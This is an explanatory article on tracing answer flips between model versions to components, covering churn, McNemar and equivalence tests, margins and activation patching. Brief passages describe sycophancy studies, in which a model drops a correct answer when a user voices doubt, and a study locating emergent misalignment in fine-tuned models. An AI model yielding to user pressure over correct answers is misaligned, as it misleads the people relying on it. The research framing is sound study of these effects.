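# Tracing changes in model behaviour from flipped examples to model components

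## What a flipped example is, and what it means to trace it to a component

After releasing a machine learning model, developers often retrain it, fine-tune it on new data, or store its weights with fewer bits to reduce the computing resources it needs (quantisation). Users also reword the prompts they send to it. The usual check after such a change is accuracy, the share of test questions that the model answers correctly. Accuracy can stay almost level while many answers go from right to wrong and about as many go from wrong to right. Researchers find these examples by running the model on the same inputs before and after the change and picking out those whose correctness changed. They then alter parts of the network to find which ones the change depends on.

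In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly answered the question "Is 17077 a prime number?" Prompted to reason step by step, it checked whether the number was even, worked out its square root, listed the smaller primes and reported testing them as divisors. The June 2023 version answered "No" to the same prompt and showed no working. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked both versions 1,000 such questions, half about primes and half about composite numbers. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to about four.

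Chen and colleagues suggest that the June version lost the answer on 17077 because it skipped the working. Telling the model to reason step by step raised the March version's accuracy by 24.4 points but made practically no difference to the June version's. Narayanan and Kapoor offered another explanation in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* The first version of Chen and colleagues' study had tested only primes, so Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composites. They found that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model "composite", usually without carrying out the divisions. They interpreted this as a change in the default guess rather than the loss of an ability.

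The later, larger test by Chen and colleagues supports half of this. The June version called 98.7% of all the numbers composite (the paper reports 99.7% because of an addition error), but the March version also got most of the composites right. The two tests may disagree because they used different numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with factors below 30, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites in their range, including even numbers, which can be identified as composite from their last digit.

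Both accounts describe the model from outside. To explain the change in terms of components, a researcher would identify a part of the network and show that giving the June version the March version's values there makes it answer "Yes" on 17077 again, ideally without altering answers that were the same in both versions. This requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders could not try it on GPT-4, which they could query only through OpenAI's API.

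### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises each token's vector. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as the model's running state for that token. The technical name for this state is the residual stream. You can picture it as a running sum, because each part of a layer takes the current total as input and adds its own output to it.

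A layer contains an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text. It has several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own pattern of which tokens to read from. The MLP block processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the running sum into an output score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores become probabilities. GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied model, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

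Here, a component is any part of a model that an experimenter can intervene on separately: a layer, a block, a head, an operation type or a set of weights. The right size is a matter of judgement. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the options and finds drawbacks in all of them. Whole layers are few and quick to test but coarse, while *n* single neurons allow 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, far too many to try.

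### Three comparisons

First, an experimenter can vary the model while keeping the input fixed, as in the GPT-4 case. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) also uses this design. It trained a new fact into a model and rechecked connected facts with exactly the same question strings. It kept only facts that the model had right before the update, so its flip rate counts losses but not gains. It also asked 50 unrelated questions to distinguish the spread of one error from a general breakdown.

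One can also keep the model fixed and vary the input. In an experiment from *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to follow a small arithmetic program for 54 rounds and judge whether the result was smaller or larger than 93.5. The true result was 87. The model got 93 and correctly answered "smaller". It kept that answer after a neutral follow-up. When the follow-up began with an extra sentence in which the user claimed to be fairly confident that the answer was wrong, the model recalculated and got 94, which is above the threshold. The first answer was right partly by luck, so a count of correct answers can include some that rest on faulty computation.

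In the remaining comparison, the experimenter runs the model twice on the same input, overwriting or removing a component in one of the runs. Only this comparison intervenes inside the model, and researchers usually combine it with one of the others. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports how often answers flipped after corrective and misleading cues, with and without pruning parts of the model. Pruning reduced harmful flips from right to wrong, but in nearly every condition it also reduced useful flips from wrong to right. The pruned parts therefore seem to matter for revising answers in general. Counting only the harmful flips would have made the pruning look like a fix without side effects.

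### Four outcomes, and a wider notion of change

Two matched runs give each example one of four outcomes. In *Polytropos*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed a recogniser model photographs of 230 museum objects and asked which culture each came from. Then they showed it pictures that an image generator had made from curators' written descriptions of the same objects. Their published percentages give the following counts, which are small enough to follow by hand.

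| | Right on the generated picture | Wrong on the generated picture |
|---|---|---|
| **Right on the photograph** | 95 (right-right) | 27 (lost) |
| **Wrong on the photograph** | 25 (gained) | 83 (wrong-wrong) |

The lost and gained examples are the flips. Correct answers went from 122 to 120, a net change of −0.9 percentage points. Churn, the share of examples that flipped in either direction, was 52 out of 230, or 22.6%. (Whether 27 losses against 25 gains is more than chance is a question for paired statistical tests.)

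A decision change is broader than a flip. It occurs whenever the model's chosen answer differs between the runs, whether or not its correctness changes. On a four-option question, a model can move from one wrong option to another, and the example stays in the wrong-wrong cell. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared language models with compressed versions of the same models and left such moves out of their flip count. They reasoned that users may care less about these moves, and that two models seldom produce exactly the same wrong text in open-ended tasks. Including them would have raised the count by 19% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, and by 43% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), however, describes the same metric as the share of answers that change, which, read literally, includes wrong-to-wrong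 moves.

On yes/no questions, every changed answer is a flip, because it changes whether the model is correct. On questions with many possible answers, the distinction between a changed answer and a flip can matter a great deal. Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to count the "happy numbers" (a class defined by repeatedly squaring and adding digits) in a given interval. Between March and June, 67.6% of its answers changed and accuracy fell by 48.4 points, so at least 48.4% of the answers went from right to wrong. The totals don't show how many of the other 19.2% were also flips and how many replaced one wrong count with another.

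### Both outcomes of one example

In statisticians' notation, $Y_i(0)$ is the outcome for example *i* under the old version and $Y_i(1)$ is the outcome under the new one, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The effect of the update on that example is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$, which is −1 for a lost example, +1 for a gained one and 0 otherwise. The average of these effects is the net change.

The notation comes from the study of treatments, where one of the two values is always missing because a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient. *Causal programming* (2018) quotes the statistician Paul Holland's name for this obstacle, the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) explains that, as a result, nobody can sample from the joint distribution of the two potential outcomes. For example, a trial might have 230 patients in each arm, of whom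 122 recover under one treatment and 120 under the other. In a single group of 230 with those totals, the number who would recover only under the first treatment could be anything from 2 to 110.

A model does not have this limitation, because the experimenter can run it again. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) makes this point explicitly, and it brought the framework described below to language models. The four-outcome table is the joint distribution that a trial can never observe.

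The argument assumes that a rerun gives the same result. Chen and colleagues queried GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves a little randomness in the choice of each token. Even a nominally deterministic model can give different results between runs. *Sirius-Tiamat* cites work by Blagojevich and Sunderland in which a change of engine, a restart or a different batch was enough to produce flips. These flips make up a noise floor, and only churn above it can count as an effect of the update.

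Leaving noise aside, the update caused the flip on 17077. Mueller and colleagues start from the philosopher David Lewis's test, under which one event depends causally on another if it happens when the other does and would not have happened without it. The answer is wrong with the update and right without it, so the flip meets this test. But naming the update as the cause is not very informative, because "the update" is a bundle of changes. OpenAI did not disclose what was in it, and even a fully documented round of training can shift the weights in every layer at once.

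Suppose an update changes *K* parts of a model, and each part can be in its old or new state. There are then 2<sup>*K*</sup> possible mixtures, or 4,096 for a 12-layer model if each layer counts as one part. A before-and-after comparison covers two of them, all old and all new. Localisation means testing some of the mixtures in between to find which of the changed parts the flip depends on.

### Total and indirect effects

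Causal mediation analysis supplies the terms for this. Judea Pearl (Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that dates from 2001) uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The total effect is the difference that the drug makes by every route:

$$TE = Y_{x}(u) - Y_{x^*}(u)$$

Here *u* is the patient, *x*\* the untreated condition and *x* the treated one. The indirect effect is the part that travels through the aspirin. To define it, Pearl withholds the drug but gives the patient as much aspirin as he or she would have taken under treatment:

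$$IE = Y_{x^*,\,Z_{x}(u)}(u) - Y_{x^*}(u)$$

where $Z_x(u)$ is the value that the mediator, the aspirin, takes under treatment. For people this would require observing the same person in both conditions. For a model it takes a recording of the component's output in one run and an extra run with that output inserted, the procedure known as activation patching.

Vig and colleagues treated heads and neurons as mediators, the components through which a change in the prompt affects the output. After "The nurse said that", their model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. The total effect is the change in the ratio divided by its starting value, or about 92.6. To get the indirect effect of one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt, set only that neuron to its value from the "man" run, and measured how the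 ratio changed. In a related test on pronouns, intervening on ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them.

For a lost example, *x*\* is the old version, *x* is the new version, and *Y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, so the total effect is −1. A component has an indirect effect of −1 if inserting its output from the new version into the old version's run is enough to make the answer wrong. A component that only weakens the right answer has an indirect effect of zero, because *Y* doesn't change. Measuring the margin, the lead of the top answer over the runner-up, can detect such partial effects.

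A component with a large indirect effect carries the change, but the change may not have begun there. A head's output can differ between versions because its own weights changed or because earlier layers now give it different input. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares a base model with copies that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned, and ranks heads by patching them on identical prompts. The paper uses a layer where the difference was large and consistent, and warns that this choice does not identify where the misalignment first arises.

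Patching between two runs does not reveal components that work the same way in both. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds the components that process the person but misses those that make the answer a country. A trace of the 17077 flip would likewise miss any component that processes the digits the same way in March and June, even if the model could not answer without it.

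The effects of separate components also need not add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. The treatment cures the patient, but the drug's direct effect is zero because it does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the indirect effect is zero too. Similarly, a flip can require two components to change together, so that inserting either one's new value into the old run leaves the answer right. Restoring either one's old value in the new run would correct the answer, showing that both components matter. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat restoring a behaviour and breaking it as different experiments that can give different results.

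This matters more in some cases than in others. When Vig and colleagues added up the separate effects of the heads they studied, the sum differed from the joint effect by at most about 11%. Direct and indirect effects also roughly summed to the total effect, which surprised them because the network is nonlinear. The definitions don't guarantee the same for another model or another kind of change.

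## What paired counts show that an accuracy difference hides

Suppose a developer runs the old and new versions of a model on the same 1,000 questions. The old version gets 750 right and the new one gets 740, so accuracy falls by one percentage point. The new version could have lost ten correct answers and gained none, a churn of 1%, or lost 260 and gained 250, a churn of 51%.

The developer can settle this by comparing the runs question by question. Write *b* for the number of lost examples, *c* for the number gained, *d* for those right in both runs and *n* for the total. Accuracy is (*b* + *d*)/*n* for the old version and (*c* + *d*)/*n* for the new one. Subtracting the first from the second removes *d*:

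$$\text{net change} = \frac{c-b}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{churn} = \frac{c+b}{n}$$

Suppose the comparison covers 1,000 examples and finds 60 lost and 50 gained. The net change is −1 point and the churn is 11%. A reader can't recover the two counts from the net change alone, but can if the churn is also reported, since the lost share is (churn − net change) / 2 and the gained share is (churn + net change) / 2.

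### Testing whether the imbalance is chance

Sixty losses against fifty gains might reflect a real decline, or just the questions that happened to be in the test. The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for this kind of problem in 1947, and Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapted it to compressed language models. If the two versions are equally accurate, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, give no hint about which version is better, so the test ignores them:

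$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-50)^2}{110} \approx 0.91$$

If two versions are equally accurate, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 about one time in twenty. A value of 0.91 gives a *p*-value of about 0.34, so equally accurate versions would produce a gap at least this large in about a third of such comparisons. With 110 flips, the split would have to reach 66 to 44 to be significant at the 5% level. Kübler and colleagues use an exact, one-sided test because they only want to detect decline. Its *p*-value here is the probability of getting 60 or more heads in 110 fair coin tosses, about 20%. The split for the museum objects described earlier, 27 lost and 25 gained, is far from significant (*p* ≈ 0.78).

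The same counts give a standard error for the net change. Each question contributes −1, 0 or +1, and the variance of these values is the churn minus the square of the net change:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.11 - 0.01^2}{1000}} \approx 1.05 \text{ points}$$

A 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −3.1 to +1.1 points. If the developer had treated the runs as two unrelated samples, each with an accuracy near 75%, the standard error would have been

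$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25}{1000}} \approx 1.94 \text{ points}$$

and the interval would have run from −4.8 to +2.8. The unpaired formula allows for one version drawing an easier set of questions than the other, which cannot happen when both answer the same set. An unpaired comparison would need about 3.4 times as many questions to be as precise.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers report paired differences and paired standard errors when comparing models. Pairing helps most on short tests. HumanEval, a set of programming problems, has only 164 items, so a single model's score at 50% accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), pairing the models and averaging over repeated answers can reduce the standard error of a comparison to 1 or 2 points.

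Pairing can also show that a small drop in accuracy is real. Kübler and colleagues compressed the attention computation of Llama-3.1 8B, along with the stored values it reuses from earlier tokens. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points over several datasets, which many researchers would call negligible, but the paired test gave a *p*-value of about 0.00002. They also showed that deleting questions on which the two versions agree does not change the strength of the evidence, and they cut a large exam, MMLU-Pro, nearly in half while keeping most of the questions that flip.

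All of this assumes that the questions are independent. Paraphrases of one question tend to flip together, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when it estimates uncertainty.

### How researchers came to count flips

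Machine learning teams had reasons to count flips well before they had chatbots to compare. In *Launch and Iterate* (2016), Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues defined churn as the share of examples on which two successive classifiers disagree. When there are only two classes, this equals the share of examples that flip.

Cormier and colleagues worried about churn, the share of examples on which two classifiers disagree, partly because it makes improvements harder to test. Suppose classifier A is right 90% of the time and its replacement B 91%. If B keeps all of A's correct answers and fixes another 1%, churn is 1% and every disagreement favours B. The team can find disagreements by running both classifiers on unlabelled data, and labelling ten of them is enough to show that B is better. If B instead gets 9% of examples wrong that A got right, and fixes 10%, churn is 19% and each disagreement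 has only a 10 in 19 chance of favouring B. The team would then have to label almost 1,000 disagreements to be confident of the same one-point improvement. Cormier and colleagues also argued that needless changes disorient users and disrupt other software that relies on the predictions.

The question became more pressing with compression, which is meant to leave a model's behaviour unchanged. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) studied image classifiers after pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and recorded the most common label those networks gave each image. They then counted the images for which this label differed from the most common label given by 30 unpruned networks. This count measures decision changes, whether or not either label is correct.

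When Hooker and colleagues pruned 30% of the weights from image classifiers, average accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, fell from 76.68% to 76.46%, but the majority label changed on 1,819 images, about 3.6% of the test set. At 90% pruning, accuracy was 72.60% and 5,136 images had changed. Accuracy fell much more on some classes than on others. The researchers also asked 85 people to examine a sample of changed and unchanged images. The participants judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the changed images, compared with 9% of the unchanged ones. Some apparent errors after pruning may therefore be reasonable labels for images that were badly labelled in the first place.

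*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of the image classifier ResNet-152 whose training differed only in the random starting weights. Both scored 78.3% on ImageNet, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of these differences went each way, replacing one copy with the other would turn 5.2% of the images from right to wrong and another 5.2% from wrong to right. Even when ResNet-152 replaced AlexNet, a much older and weaker classifier, about 3% of the images went from right to wrong.

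Yan and colleagues call lost examples "negative flips". To compare loss rates between tests of different difficulty, they divide the loss rate by the rate expected if the two models' errors were unrelated, which is the old model's accuracy times the new model's error rate. For one retrained pair, the expected rate was about 21% of the images and the actual rate was 6.44%, so the two models shared most of their successes. The researchers then trained the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on images that the old one had classified correctly. Losses fell to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. A developer can therefore change churn a great deal without changing accuracy much.

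### Flips in compressed language models

Dutta and colleagues brought the idea to language models in 2024. They compressed chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, with 6 to 70 billion parameters, and compared each with its 16-bit original on the same questions. In their main comparison of six quantisation schemes on seven tasks, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one scheme, which kept 8 bits per weight and left the activations at 16 bits, produced a negligible number of flips.

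Churn depended on the task and on the model's size. One 4-bit scheme flipped 8–16% of the answers on MMLU but only 3–6% on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, two schemes flipped 12–30%. Larger models flipped fewer answers, although 4-bit versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 still flipped 3–8%. Dutta and colleagues also removed layers from the end of a model one at a time. Accuracy on MMLU barely fell, but flips rose almost in a straight line with the number of layers removed.

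Gains roughly balance losses, even though any change to a right answer on a four-option question is a loss and only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer is a gain. Dutta and colleagues found that wrong answers change much more often, because the model's chosen option usually leads the others by a smaller margin when it is wrong. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 under one 4-bit scheme, 5.0% of the originally right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of the originally wrong ones. Wrong answers that change also become right somewhat more than a third of the time.

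Kübler and colleagues object that calling a difference of 0–2 points negligible is arbitrary, since a paired test can often show that a drop of this size is real. They also object that Dutta and colleagues overlook the noise floor. Both objections are fair, but neither undermines the main observation that the schemes differed far more in churn than in accuracy. One scheme had negligible flips, which shows that the procedure itself did not produce flips at a rate anywhere near 13.6%.

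The same pattern appears outside compression. In their museum study, Jiang and colleagues also used pictures made from five models' descriptions of 374 objects. The recogniser did better on these pictures than on the photographs, by 2.4 to 7.0 points depending on the model, and between 16% and 21% of the objects changed outcome. The 95% confidence interval for the net gain excluded zero for only two of the five models.

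### A survey of the public record

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), Amogh Singh, a researcher at Georgia Tech, measured how common this is. He collected published results that listed the outcome for every question, matched compressed models with their originals, and kept a question only if both models had received the same prompt. This gave 1,707 comparisons, each of one model pair on one task, with models from 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. Most came from an archive of the Open LLM Leaderboard, where volunteers had submitted compressed versions of models from around 2023. The rest came from one vendor's evaluations of its own compressed Llama 3.1 models.

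| | All comparisons | Leaderboard archive | Vendor's Llama 3.1 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of comparisons | 1,707 | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median churn | 12.0% | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median net change, ignoring sign | 2.2 points | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Ratio of the two medians | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Median churn was about five times the median net change in both the older and the newer models, although the newer models changed much less in absolute terms. The median of the ratios calculated separately for each comparison is lower, at 3.85. That figure leaves out 145 comparisons in which the compressed model scored exactly the same as the original, because the ratio would require dividing by zero.

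Those 145 are the clearest cases of what an average can hide, because some answers had still flipped in 128 of them. The median churn across all 145 was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a compressed 7-billion-parameter model lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 on 198 geography questions from MMLU. About a third of the outcomes had changed, but McNemar's test correctly gives *p* = 1, since nothing suggests that either version is better.

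Exact ties like this happen partly because the tests are short. If each of 68 flips were a coin toss, they would split 34–34 about one time in ten. The ratio of churn to net change also depends on the length of the test. When two models are equally accurate, the observed net change shrinks towards zero as the developer adds questions, but churn settles at a fixed level, so the ratio keeps growing. The "five times" figure is therefore specific to these published evaluations, and would change with a different mix of test lengths. The archive also isn't a random sample of compressed models, as Singh points out. It contains whatever people chose to submit and publish.

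### Why finding no difference does not show equivalence

Developers often release compressed models with a claim such as "negligible degradation". A non-significant McNemar test doesn't support that claim. In the worked example, the test found no significant difference, but the 95% interval still included a loss of 3 points. With 100 questions instead of 1,000, only a large difference would have been significant. A developer could get a non-significant result for any two models by testing them on few enough questions.

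To show equivalence, the developer first declares a margin *m*, the largest difference that would not matter, and then starts from the assumption that the versions differ by at least that much. Two one-sided tests check this assumption, one for the new version being worse by *m* or more and the other for it being better by *m* or more. If the developer can reject both possibilities at the 5% level, the difference lies within the margin. This is the same as checking whether a 90% confidence interval fits between −*m* and +*m*. In the worked example, the 90% interval runs from −2.7 to +0.7 points, so it does not fit within a 2-point margin. The 1,000 questions therefore show neither a difference nor equivalence.

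That was also the usual situation in Singh's survey. At a 2-point margin, 121 of the 1,707 comparisons passed the equivalence test, 390 showed a significant difference, and 1,207 did neither. These counts add up to 11 more than the total, so 11 comparisons met both criteria, meaning that compression had a detectable effect that was reliably smaller than 2 points.

Singh gives a formula for the number of questions to plan for, assuming that the two models are truly equal in accuracy:

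$$n = \left(\frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})\,\sqrt{p}}{m}\right)^2$$

*p* is the expected churn, and the *z* values from the normal distribution are 1.645 for tests at the 5% level and 0.842 for a nominal 80% chance of success. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions required. The formula does not include the benchmark's difficulty. At a 2-point margin and typical churn, MMLU requires 2,164 questions and the much harder GPQA only 749, because compression flips fewer answers on GPQA.

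Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original. None declared a margin in advance, and none came with question-by-question results for the tasks in the claim, so no outsider could run the paired test. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false. Eleven included enough information to check whether the test had as many questions as the formula requires, using churn from similar models in the survey. Ten of those tests were large enough for a 2-point margin, and the other was borderline. The main problem was therefore missing data rather than too few questions.

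### Choosing between two compressed models

Singh compared GPTQ and AWQ, two popular methods for storing a model's weights in 4 bits. Both use a small sample of text, the calibration set, to decide how to round the weights. Singh drew five calibration sets from the same collection of web text and used each one with both methods. He compressed four models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on MMLU and GSM8K, which made eight combinations of model and test.

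The most extreme case was Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 GSM8K questions. Averaged over the five calibration sets, GPTQ scored 74.28% and AWQ 73.70%, a gap of 0.58 points. Beneath that gap, moving from GPTQ to AWQ lost 9.12% of the questions and gained 8.54%, for a churn of 17.66%. With this churn and a 2-point margin, the formula gives

$$n = \frac{(1.6449 + 0.8416)^2 \times 0.1766}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}730$$

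The full GSM8K test set has only 1,319 questions, fewer than the 2,730 needed, and even 2,730 is too low for an 80% chance of passing. Both one-sided tests have to succeed, and each can fail, so with 2,730 questions two truly equal methods would pass only about 60% of the time. Reaching 80% requires replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the calculation, which raises the number of questions to about 3,780.

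The winner also depended on the calibration set. GPTQ led by 2.2, 1.6, 0.2 and 1.2 points with four of the sets, and AWQ led by 2.3 points with the fifth. The order reversed at least once in five of the eight combinations. A developer who compressed the model once with each method could easily have picked the method with the lower average.

However, reversals are easy to produce when two methods are close in accuracy. If each method were equally likely to win with each calibration set, five sets would show at least one reversal 15 times out of 16. Three of the five reversals were on GSM8K, where 1,000 questions were too few to measure most of the gaps. The evidence from MMLU is stronger because Singh used more than 14,000 questions there, and changing the calibration set moved accuracy by at least 5.5 paired standard errors in every model. Averaging over the five sets also made the order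 of the methods more stable. In six of the eight combinations, the average order changed in fewer than 5% of the resamples that Singh drew from the calibration sets and questions.

All these counts depend on how answers are scored. In the same project, changing the rule for extracting answers from one model's unchanged output moved its score more than any compression did.

### When the average is enough

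Churn measures how often two versions differ, not whether the new one is worse. Swapping the old and new versions turns a decline into an improvement but leaves churn unchanged. A tenth of the images flipped between the two ResNet-152 copies, though neither copy was worse. If a company uses a model to sort a long stream of new documents, and every mistake does equal harm, then 50 new errors offset by 50 corrections leave it no worse off. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough when the benchmark closely matches the model's intended task.

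Reducing churn can also hurt performance. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) points out that many of the factors that make retrained networks disagree are crucial to their performance, so developers can't simply remove them. And some churn is the purpose of an update. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) treats gains as desirable and changes from one wrong answer to another as harmless, and aims to reduce only the losses.

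Dutta and colleagues reply that a compressed model is meant to replace the original, and that most people use language models for more than multiple-choice questions. They tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, and had GPT-4 grade the replies. Models with many flips gave noticeably worse replies. This makes flips a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show that balanced flips are harmful in themselves, because heavier compression could cause both the flips and the worse replies.

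Average accuracy is a less reliable guide when particular answers matter. If an update makes photo software mislabel a picture it used to label correctly, fixing a label in someone else's album doesn't help the picture's owner. Similarly, a program built around the old model's answers may fail where the new model gets them wrong. The average can also stay level while one group of users loses correct answers and another gains them. Churn doesn't reveal this either, so developers have to count losses and gains separately for each group.

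For the worked example, the numbers answer the following questions:

| Question | Number to use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new version get more or fewer questions right? | Net change | 1 point fewer |
| Could equally accurate versions have produced this imbalance? | McNemar's test | Yes, *p* ≈ 0.34 |
| Is the true difference smaller than 2 points? | Equivalence test | Not established |
| How many outcomes changed? | Churn | 11% |
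| How many previously right answers broke? | Lost examples as a share of the old version's right answers | 60 of 750, or 8% |

All of these numbers come from the model's answers alone, so they give no information about its components. Either damage to a single layer or slight changes to every layer could cause 60 losses and 50 gains. Two updates could even produce the same counts on entirely different questions.

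For work on components, the list of examples behind the counts is more useful than the counts themselves. It contains 60 lost examples that an intervention might restore and 50 gained ones that it might undo. It also contains 690 examples that both versions got right, which a researcher needs as a control. Restoring an old component might bring back 40 of the lost answers, but if it also broke 40 of the 690, the researcher would have little reason to think that the component specifically caused the losses.

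## Why some examples flip and others do not

A model picks the answer with the highest score. Whether one of the old version's correct answers becomes wrong therefore depends partly on its margin, which is its lead over the runner-up in the old version. A small change in the scores can reverse the choice if the margin is narrow, but has no visible effect if it is wide.

Researchers often measure the margin as the difference between the natural logarithms of the top two answers' probabilities, in units called nats. An answer with a margin of 1 nat is about 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up, and one with a margin of 0.25 nats is about 1.3 times as likely. To follow an example through an update, researchers keep measuring the margin for the answer that led in the old version. If that margin turns negative, another answer has overtaken it.

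Suppose the old version got these three questions right:

| Question | Old margin (nats) | New margin (nats) | Shift (nats) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | Lost |
| B | 6.0 | 1.5 | −4.5 | Still right |
| C | 4.0 | −1.0 | −5.0 | Lost |

A flip count treats A and C alike and leaves out B, although B's margin moved more than 20 times as far as A's.

An answer can flip only if the scores change enough to erase its lead over the runner-up. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves for image classifiers that this lead must be no larger than the change in the leading answer's score plus the largest change in any other score. For example, if no score moves by more than 0.2, an answer that leads by more than 0.4 cannot flip. The proof does not depend on how the classifier works.

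Experiments with language models show the same dependence on margins. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) reworded French questions and sorted the originally correct answers into four groups by margin. In all six models, the most answers became incorrect in the group with the smallest margins. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) found that quantisation changed 47% of token choices with a margin below 0.1 in one model and 51% in another.

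These are correlations, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) changed the margins directly. It trained models to widen them, then counted the tokens that changed because of the tiny rounding differences that arise when inputs are processed in different batches. The training reduced that count by 35% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. It did not shrink the largest rounding differences, which could still flip answers with margins as wide as those they could flip before training.

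### Estimating how many decisions change

Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions whose margins have a density of 0.08 per nat near zero. About 0.08 × 0.25 = 2% of the decisions, or 200, have margins below 0.25 nats. If an update moves every margin by 0.25 nats, half towards zero and half away, about 100 of those 200 decisions flip, which is 1% of the total.

In practice, margins move by different amounts, but the same reasoning works with the average. Write $g$ for the margin, $\Delta g$ for its shift and $\rho(0)$ for the density of margins at zero. A decision changes when $\Delta g < -g$. A shift of size *s* towards zero overturns margins between 0 and *s*, which make up a share of about $\rho(0)\,s$. Only half of the shifts go in that direction, so

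$$\text{share of decisions changed} \approx \frac{\rho(0)\;\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|}{2} = \frac{0.08 \times 0.25}{2} = 1\%$$

The approximation requires the shifts to be small compared with the spread of the margins, unrelated to the margin, and equally likely to be positive or negative. It also leaves out cases where a third answer overtakes the top two.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared predicted and measured changes in next-token choices. The median ratio of measured to predicted changes was between 0.93 and 1.09 on each of five collections of text. Among near ties, the typical compressed model moved 50.4% of the margins towards zero. When the choice changed, the runner-up replaced the top token in a median of 87% of cases, and a lower-ranked token replaced it in the rest.

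The share of decisions with margins near zero depends on the test as well as the model. *Sirius-Tiamat* compressed a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between named options. On question types from its training, the model's median margin was 5.7 nats, and rounding the weights to 4 bits changed 4.3% of decisions. On questions from public benchmarks, the median margin was 0.7 nats, and the same rounding changed 21.4%. Much of the difference arises because 59% of the benchmark decisions had margins below 1 nat, compared with 4% of the familiar ones. The two rates alone therefore don't show that compression damaged whatever the model uses to answer benchmark questions.

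### Predicting changes from shifts in probability

Reports on compressed models often give a divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. Two common measures are total variation and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p_v$ and $q_v$ are the old and new probabilities of token *v*, they are

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p_v-q_v| \qquad\qquad KL = \sum_v p_v \ln\frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

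Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. KL divergence is the average log ratio of the old probability to the new one, weighted by the old probabilities. In the following example, there are only two possible tokens:

| | Old probabilities | New probabilities | Total variation | KL divergence | Leading token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | 52%, 48% | 48%, 52% | 0.04 | 0.003 nats | Changes |
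| Clear lead | 90%, 10% | 86%, 14% | 0.04 | 0.007 nats | Stays the same |

Neither measure shows whether a particular decision changed. The KL divergence is even larger in the case where the leading token stays the same. But the average of either measure over many tokens can predict how many decisions change.

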